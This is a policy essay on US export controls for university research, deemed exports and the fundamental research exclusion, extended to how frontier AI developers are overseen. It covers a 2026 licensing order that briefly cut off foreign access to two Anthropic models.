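A plan is usually short. It lists the controlled item, the room and computers where the team will keep it, and the people who may use it, all of whom sign the plan. Whether it works then depends on ordinary habits, such as who gets a copy of the weekly report, which is where John Roth's informal plan failed.

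The first step also depends on contract officials whom the university doesn't control. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, noted that government and industry were increasingly putting secrecy clauses into contracts for work that universities considered fundamental. FAS's *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) complained that GAO had buried this finding and recommended nothing about it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) reports that universities were still complaining that Pentagon officials misunderstood the term "fundamental research". The Pentagon admitted that some of its officials had interpreted the rules inconsistently.

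The government asks about deemed exports directly when a university sponsors a foreign employee for an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers. Since February 2011, the university has had to certify on Form I-129, which it files with the immigration service, that it has reviewed the export rules. It must also certify either that no license is needed for what the employee will see or that it will keep controlled technology from them until it has one. It signs under penalty of perjury, but the immigration service doesn't visit the laboratory to check the answer. Doctoral students on student visas and visiting scholars on exchange visas don't need this form, and they may well outnumber the foreign employees in an AI laboratory.

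If the officer discovers a violation, she can report it to BIS. The university first sends a short notice and then generally has 180 days to provide a full account. BIS reduces penalties for those who report violations voluntarily, and since 2024 it has also treated deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. These rules give a university good reason to report the violations it finds, but they do little to uncover others, which the professor who committed them is often best placed to notice.

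### The 2004 audit

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published a blunt review of this system, *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology*. Its auditors interviewed BIS officials, the FBI, universities, federal laboratories, three technology companies and two defense contractors. They also chose 111 deemed export licenses to study in detail, but BIS couldn't produce the supporting files because of computer problems.

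In the 2003 fiscal year, BIS handled 12,446 export applications, of which about 846 were for deemed exports. It approved 777 of those, rejected nine and returned the other 60 without a decision. Four companies filed more than 60 percent of the deemed-export applications, so all other applicants, including universities, filed fewer than 340.

BIS attached conditions to many licenses, such as keeping the foreign employee away from defense contracts. It never visited license holders to see whether they obeyed, and told the auditors it didn't have the resources. The program for dangerous pathogens, by contrast, inspects its laboratories regularly.

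The auditors also found that BIS had approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranians and Iraqis over four years, despite a general policy of refusing exports to their countries. BIS's lawyers had concluded that a ban on exports to Iran didn't apply to Iranians in the United States. That is odd, since the deemed export rule treats sharing technology with a foreign national as exporting it to their country. The interpretation is also fairly humane, as many Iranian engineers in America have no wish to help the Iranian government.

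The inspector general thought the research exclusion and similar exemptions let many foreign students and researchers avoid the rule. The office had made the same complaint in 1999 and 2000. BIS had raised it with the National Security Council in 2000, but nothing had happened. This time the auditors recommended two changes that BIS could make on its own.

Some BIS officials and the inspector general disagreed about the word "use". Technology for the use of a controlled machine can need a license even in a project that is otherwise fundamental research. The EAR defined use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Some BIS officials took the "and" literally, so a professor could teach a foreign student to operate a controlled machine without a license as long as she didn't teach him all six activities. The inspector general thought any one of the six should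 count as use.

The inspector general also wanted BIS to stop going only by a person's latest citizenship or residency, and to require a license whenever one would be needed for the person's country of birth.

The auditors then visited two of the Commerce Department's own science agencies. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), officials believed that most of their research was fundamental and therefore exempt. They didn't know that instructions for using controlled equipment might still need a license. The auditors found a controlled machine tool at a Maryland laboratory that hosted about 45 foreign researchers at a time, and it was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its manual. If scientists in the same department as BIS misunderstood the exclusion, some universities probably did too.

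### The rule BIS dropped

COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), written with AAU, said the recommendations caused universities "grave concern". BIS nonetheless asked for public comment on both changes in March 2005.

The change to "use" would have affected universities most. A university would have had to check which of its laboratory machines had controlled operating instructions, then find out where every foreign student near those machines had been born. BIS received more than 300 comments, most of them hostile. At the end of May 2006 it withdrew the proposal, kept the latest-citizenship rule and confirmed that "use" meant all six activities together.

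BIS referred the larger problem to a new Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which had members from industry and universities and was chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the deemed export rule no longer worked and that the government should replace it. It proposed a much shorter list of controlled technologies, which outside experts would review every year, and easier treatment for organizations that earned a trusted status. It agreed with the inspector general that a person's most recent citizenship was too crude a test, and wanted officials to consider where the person had been born, lived and worked.

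This was a sensible bargain, with closer checks on people in exchange for far fewer controlled subjects. BIS asked for comments on it in 2008 and created another advisory committee, but didn't adopt the bargain. The test is still based only on a person's most recent citizenship or residency, and the control list is still long.

### What GAO kept finding

For the December 2006 report *Export Controls*, Congress's auditor, GAO, met officials from 13 universities, chosen based on their foreign student numbers, license applications and federal funding. GAO found that the Commerce and State Departments concentrated on processing license applications, mostly from industry. The government already had data on foreign students' nationalities and on universities' research for federal agencies, which could have helped it find weak spots.

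In February 2011 GAO reported that BIS had nearly stopped screening visa applications from abroad for people whose jobs might require a deemed export license. BIS screened tens of thousands of applications in 2001 but only about 150 in 2009. The certification on Form I-129 began the same month as GAO's report, so employers took over much of the job of identifying these people.

For its 2020 review, GAO visited nine of 292 universities that each spent more than $15 million a year on research. Seven had practices broadly in line with the government's guidelines. Some had gaps in risk assessment, training, internal audits or their compliance manuals. This is the most reassuring evidence about universities on the public record, but GAO didn't verify that the universities did what they described, it promised not to name them, and nine universities can't represent the rest. GAO made four recommendations,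 mostly for clearer guidance on matters such as fundamental research, and the agencies accepted all of them.

GAO's 2022 review, *Export Controls*, found that agencies had made limited efforts to assess which universities were at risk of unauthorized deemed exports. GAO had asked for a similar assessment in 2006. Commerce, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI agreed to all eight of the 2022 recommendations.

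BIS's small staff and the low number of university licenses help explain why so little changed. In the mid-2020s BIS had roughly 600 employees to deal with every exporter in the country, and only a minority were investigators. From 2014 to 2018 it approved 504 license applications from universities, about 100 a year, covering physical shipments as well as deemed exports. Across GAO's 292 research universities, that is an average of about one license per university every three years.

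American universities had 112,622 foreign doctoral students in science, engineering and mathematics in 2018, or about 1,100 for each license approved in a year. That ratio is fine if the exclusion works as intended, since nearly all those students are doing research that needs no license. But a university that wrongly classified all its research as fundamental would also apply for very few licenses, and BIS has no routine way to distinguish the two cases.

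### Checking partners instead of technology

Since 2021 the government has been building a system it calls research security alongside export controls. Its officials mainly examine who a university's partners are, and they enforce their decisions by withholding grants.

The foundation is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in the last week of his first term. The Biden administration kept it and told agencies to collect more information from universities about their researchers' foreign ties and to require research security programs, according to Mayer Brown. The Pentagon built on this with a table of risk factors for reviewing fundamental research proposals. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* describes the version of March 2026, which Pentagon offices must use before making an award. ("Department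 of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

In the table, the Department of War is fairly tolerant of international collaboration. It describes such collaboration as important to fundamental research and doesn't treat co-authorship or joint patents alone as enough reason to refuse a grant.

The Pentagon's blacklist is much stricter. Section 1286 of the 2019 defense act required the department to name foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. The latest version, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026. It has 130 entries, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. Most of the rest are Russian or Iranian.

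Since the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution or uses its equipment. Classifying a project as fundamental research can therefore exempt it from EAR licensing, and so protect the researchers from prosecution, while also making it subject to the Pentagon's funding ban.

Earlier versions of the Pentagon list consisted mostly of institutions with military links. The new one includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading general universities. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) quoted Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint, who called this a "watershed moment". China Daily is a state newspaper and had reason to choose critics, but Simon's point that the line between civilian and defense universities is fading seems right.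 The list is still narrower than Senator Cotton's bill on Chinese partners. It leaves out Peking University, and its only entry from Tsinghua is a center for security studies.

### Two weeks to review foreign ties

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War announced that it had ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with listed institutions and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded language and culture centers. The universities had to assess whether any sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August. Their eligibility for future federal research funding depended on complying.

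Neither the Pentagon nor the official who leaked the names to DefenseScoop explained why the Pentagon had chosen these 30 universities, which ranged from Harvard and MIT to Portland State. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*, quoted Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, who objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said the council had helped the Pentagon draw up the first version of the list, and most of the council's members had since moved away from research with the institutions on it. The lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026), in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, advised universities to find out the legal authority for the request and not to end foreign relationships automatically.

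By 19 October, all 30 audited universities had dealt with their listed partners to the Pentagon's satisfaction. The Pentagon counted more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some universities ended relationships with unlisted institutions as a precaution.

A threat to funding got 30 universities to take 80 actions in two months, more than export control auditors had managed in two decades. It is less clear how much those actions achieved, because they average fewer than three per university and "action" could cover a dormant exchange agreement as easily as a joint laboratory. The precautionary terminations do support COGR's warning that universities facing vague rules give up more than the rules require.

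Congress considered going further but dropped the proposal. According to Mayer Brown, a draft amendment to the 2026 defense act would have required universities to keep track of people who had worked on certain Pentagon-funded research after they left, and to report any later work for designated foreign institutions to the Commerce Department. This would have targeted the lawful flow of know-how, which neither BIS nor the blacklist can track once a researcher goes home.

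NIST, whose staff had misread the exclusion in 2004, has since moved in the opposite direction, toward tighter restrictions. AIP's *The Week of Feb 23, 2026* (2026) relayed a report that the agency had begun limiting foreign graduate students and postdocs to three years of research there. Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote that no foreign student could finish a doctorate at NIST under that limit. The agency answered that the policy was still under development. A three-year limit doesn't separate sensitive work from harmless work, but it is simple to enforce, which is probably its attraction.

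### Safety teams and auditors

A regulator for frontier models would have a much easier job than BIS in one respect, because it would have only a small number of companies to watch instead of hundreds of universities. It could station inspectors at each company.

The companies already have their own safety teams. Like a university's export control officer, these teams work for the institution they check and can see nearly everything. They can also stop a model if management listens. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The decision was costly, and no law required it.

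An AI company's safety team enforces company policy, which the company can change. A chief executive who overrules the team usually breaks no law, whereas a professor who overrules an export control officer risks prison.

The people on these teams are also in a weak position. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the three say they fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

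The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

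Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors will start work a month before they have settled standards to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor. That works tolerably well in accounting because auditors have detailed standards, a licensing body and a fear of lawsuits, but AI auditors have little of this yet. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise, not a statute, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

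### Outside evaluators with a desk

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

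This is better than testing a model through a public account, because an evaluator inside the company may see models that no customer ever uses. Laws that apply only from release don't cover those models. The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, though. A bank examiner works for the government, the bank can't choose its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to stop what it is doing, while METR can only write a report.

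Evaluators with access may also fail to understand what they see. The evaluator METR titled a November 2026 post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### Government offices

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office within NIST, tests models that companies agree to share. It can't block a release. The draft SAFE AI Act would change that. If NIST's limit on foreign students and postdocs became policy and covered CAISI, the office would lose some of the people best able to do the testing.

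California receives more information than CAISI can demand. Its Office of Emergency Services gets regular risk summaries from large developers, as well as reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or within a day if somebody is in imminent danger. The state exempts these incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous summaries. It can't inspect a model or order a company to stop using one. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Texas A&M paid that amount in 2008 over its pathogen laboratories, but it is a trivial sum for OpenAI.

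California's law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who reports a concern to one, such as METR, apparently has no protection under the law.

When the RAISE Act takes effect, New York's Department of Financial Services will have an office for frontier developers. The department employs bank examiners, but the act doesn't give the new office examiners' powers over AI companies. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

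The strongest regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and request access to it, including its source code. It can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its jurisdiction is limited, however, because the act probably does not cover a model that the developer never markets.

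| Who checks | What they may see | What they may publish | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Nearly everything | What the company allows | Whatever management agrees to stop |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Internal controls, with standards still to come | Not settled | Nothing by law |
| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | Nothing |
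| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls in an agreed scope | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays | Nothing |
| CAISI | Models that companies agree to share | Its evaluations, subject to those agreements | Nothing |
| California | Incident reports and risk summaries | Anonymous summaries of incidents | Nothing directly; it can sue for fines |
| EU AI Office | Documents and the model itself, possibly with source code | Limited by confidentiality rules | Sales and use in Europe |

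The bodies with the most access to AI companies, such as METR, can't stop anything the companies do. The AI Office can order a model off the market, but it may have no authority over models that companies keep internal. A proper inspector would need both METR's access and the AI Office's powers, and the SAFE draft comes closest to creating one.

### Nobody for the exempt laboratory

All of these arrangements concern developers. Suppose a company gives the weights of a dangerous model to a university group under a research exemption. The accord covers six companies, and the evaluators embedded in them stay in the companies' offices. The laws in California, New York and Europe mostly wouldn't apply to the group, either because it didn't train the model or because they exempt its research. The university's export control officer would be the only person checking on the group, and her training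 is in shipping rules and contract clauses.

BIS would be a poor choice to supervise researchers because it has rarely inspected a university without an invitation. CAISI knows far more about models but has no field inspectors. The pathogen program has the right powers but no expertise in AI. The most likely answer is a small new office with the pathogen program's powers and CAISI's staff, which would be affordable if only a few dozen laboratories held frontier model weights.

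Alternatively, the weights could stay with the developer and researchers could go there to use them, as METR's staff now go to Anthropic. The developer could then monitor visitors with the same staff and logs it uses for its own engineers, but it would also decide whom to admit.

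## What happened when a model was controlled without a research exemption

In June 2026 the US government began requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, even a doctoral student in Texas or an engineer on Anthropic's own staff. The requirement lasted 18 days and had no exemption for research.

### Three letters' worth of rules in 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security program. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of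 Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later the government learned of a reported way past Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The wording, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also covered deemed exports. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He gave no details of the concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access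 to Fable 5* (2026).

This was an is-informed letter that covered all foreigners worldwide. BIS regularly uses such letters more narrowly, to tell chip companies that they need a license to supply particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

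Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of almost daily talks. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the partners on an attached list, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

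The second letter left the rule on Fable 5 in place. The table shows which models Anthropic needed a license to share with each person, whether or not the models were switched on.

| Person | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic | Both | Fable 5 | Neither |
| Foreign employee of a listed partner | Both | Fable 5 | Neither |
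| Foreign student at an unlisted US university | Both | Both | Neither |

For four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use the version with fewer safeguards without a license but needed one for the version with more.

On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests, to block the reported method. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, quick warning of serious new ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a license to restore access to Mythos 5 for its wider group of partners, including foreign ones, but it was still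 working with the government on doing so.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 export control statute and lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. It applies even to items not on the control list, which mattered because the government had disowned the list's only entry for model weights a year earlier.

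Neither provision fits well. Section 744.22 covers a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada. The government could correctly answer that a Chinese agent can hide behind a Canadian account, but the agent could hide behind an American one just as easily.

Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the other provision, section 4817 (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, partly answered at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

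A larger doubt is whether it counts as an export at all when a foreigner types a question into a hosted model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

BIS's abandoned entry for model weights was in the technology section of the control list, so giving the weights to a foreign person in California would probably be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would affect only foreign employees who can open the files.

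Some answers could also be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, Lutnick required a license for the models themselves. He didn't mention any kind of answer, or any controlled item that answers would help someone build.

The remaining possible basis for control is access, but BIS's own past statements weigh against it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as a release either. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote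 Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have that power yet. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt.

The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on Claude's answers, a process called distillation, so giving it access starts to look like giving it the technology. Anthropic itself has complained loudly about distillation. Harvard Law Review counters with the rule on object code. People can reverse engineer a compiled program, with difficulty, yet the EAR doesn't treat showing one to a foreigner as a deemed export. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it might justify limiting volume but not barring a Canadian from asking a single question.

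On the rules as written, then, Lutnick was on firm ground only against foreign employees who handle the weights.

### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. It also argued that Fable 5 was "informational material", which Congress has exempted from emergency sanctions. The second argument looks weaker because that exemption is part of the sanctions law, which Lutnick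 hadn't relied on.

No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion". But a customer whose access has been restored has little left to sue over, and the government can end any such case by withdrawing the letter.

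### The November rule on chips

BIS could have settled the question in its remote access rule of 19 November 2026 but avoided it. The rule's new section 744.24 requires a license for advanced chips only if the exporter knows that the data center will supply Chinese companies, or others from restricted countries, with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, which would need roughly four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations.

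This rule controls the export of chips. It treats a Chinese company's remote use of a chip as a reason to require a license for the hardware, so BIS didn't have to decide whether renting out computing power is itself an export. The rule classifies customers by where the company or its parent is headquartered, so it covers a Chinese company's Canadian subsidiary but not a Chinese student who rents chips through a university in Ohio.

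This doesn't settle whether a prompt to a hosted model is an export, or whether Lutnick's June letter was lawful. The same rule deleted the unused entry for weights, so BIS would probably have to send another letter to control a model now. Mayer Brown suggested a better route in June. BIS could put models above stated technical limits into 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, where every developer could read the limits in advance.

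### Why the research exclusion didn't help

Lutnick didn't suspend the fundamental research exclusion, and didn't need to, because it covered neither model. If it had covered either one, the letter would have had no force over that model. Work that meets the test in section 734.8 is not subject to the EAR, and BIS can use section 744.22 only on items that are.

A French postdoc in Texas, for example, might have been using Fable 5 to write analysis code for a paper. The exclusion covers her results, since she means to publish them, but not the model, which didn't arise from her research. Her position is like that of the student whose group borrowed a chip company's source code, but worse. The company could give that student a compiled program to run, whereas under the June letter even running the model required a license.

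She also couldn't apply for the license herself. Lutnick had told Anthropic to apply, so she would have depended on a company with hundreds of millions of users to apply on her behalf.

It makes no difference if she is studying the model itself. Suppose she was testing Fable 5's safeguards and planned to publish everything. She can share her measurements and drafts with anyone because they arise during the research, but the model still comes from outside it.

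A British engineer at Anthropic has a better claim, because the model does arise from her work. The exclusion is open to companies, and much of her work would count as basic or applied research in any university. But she fails the other half of the test, because Anthropic has chosen to keep the weights proprietary and doesn't intend to publish them. She can discuss one of her safety papers with colleagues from any country if the company has cleared it for publication, but she can't run its experiments without the model.

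Had Anthropic been planning to post the weights online, the exclusion would have had a much stronger claim to cover her.

A research exemption would help the postdoc only if it covered work done *with* a controlled model as well as the results of that work. The exemption for trusted partners covered both for the institutions on Lutnick's list. It resembles the vetting condition in the proposals for a conditional exemption, except that nobody published criteria for getting on the list and institutions left off it could not appeal.

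### Who lost access

The clearest case of disrupted research was at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for the kind of weakness that worried Lutnick. According to The Next Web, the institute was in the middle of evaluating the two models when they became unavailable.

Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access. DW cited a New York Times report that the order could shut out employees in Canada and Britain. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic still produced its fix within the 18 days, but it is unclear how many engineers the order kept away or how much faster the work would have gone with them.

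Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts outside the company, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Effects on universities are much harder to find. Semafor's description of the approved list mentions companies and government agencies but no universities. Still, Fable 5 was only three days old when it became unavailable, so few academic projects can have depended on it. Anyone who had started using it could go back to an older model or use a competitor's. The same order against a model that laboratories had used for a year would do much more damage.

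Some of the damage may have come later. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, though it gave comparable American organizations access, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Reportedly, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic hasn't explained the decision, so the link to June is a guess, but it had an obvious reason to be careful after losing its best products for 18 days over foreign access.

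### The government's case

The government could point to a real danger. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If people could get past the safeguards, the public had access to something close to Mythos 5.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest defense of the export control. By Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the problem, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and Anthropic refused, so the control was a last resort. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI did the technical assessment. A Commerce spokesman said the whole matter had taken only two weeks.

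No statute let the government directly order a model off the market, so officials who believed they had only hours to act used existing law.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It called the weakness minor and said other public models had the same abilities without any bypass. It also said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If accurate, that is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting that followed its refusal to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, which did not ease suspicion that the government was acting on a grudge.

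Outsiders can't determine the government's motive. But even if every official acted in good faith, an export control was the wrong tool for the stated problem, because a way past the safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The government wanted a recall, and it got one only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones.

### What 18 days can show about a nationality test

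The shutdown, often the first example people cite against sorting AI users by nationality, is weaker evidence than it seems because Anthropic had only 90 minutes to act. With six months, it could have asked customers for documents, as banks do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now need such checks.

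Nationality checks would be harder to run than a bank's identity checks, because an ordinary driving license does not generally prove citizenship. Many users also reach a model through another company's product. Legion was an American customer with an American address, and the foreign persons were its programmers. To comply properly, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and perhaps of its customers' customers.

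None of that applies to a laboratory. Anthropic knows who its engineers are, and a university knows who is in a research group and usually what visa they hold. Export control officers have applied a nationality test to groups like these for decades. So the June episode doesn't show that such a test would be unworkable for the few dozen teams that might hold dangerous weights under a research exemption. What it does suggest is that the test picks out the wrong people. Once officials had two weeks to think, they freed the foreign staff of Anthropic and of every listed partner, whatever their citizenship, and kept the license requirement for everyone else abroad. They had come round to trusting employers. (They may also just have been giving ground in a negotiation.)

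The episode ended in a deal, so nobody learned how fast BIS could process licenses for a hosted model, or whether it would have granted any. There is no public evidence that the order stopped a foreign intelligence service from doing anything, and the models had been out for so little time that there may have been nothing to stop.

BIS still has that power, too. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order of 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release, though HSF Kramer reasonably asks in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary it is.

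A second order might meet less opposition. The June restrictions also applied to Americans, and American customers, executives and members of Congress complained within days. If developers build nationality checks before the next order, it could shut out only foreign users, including most of the doctoral students in a typical AI group. Foreign users have far fewer people in Washington to complain for them.
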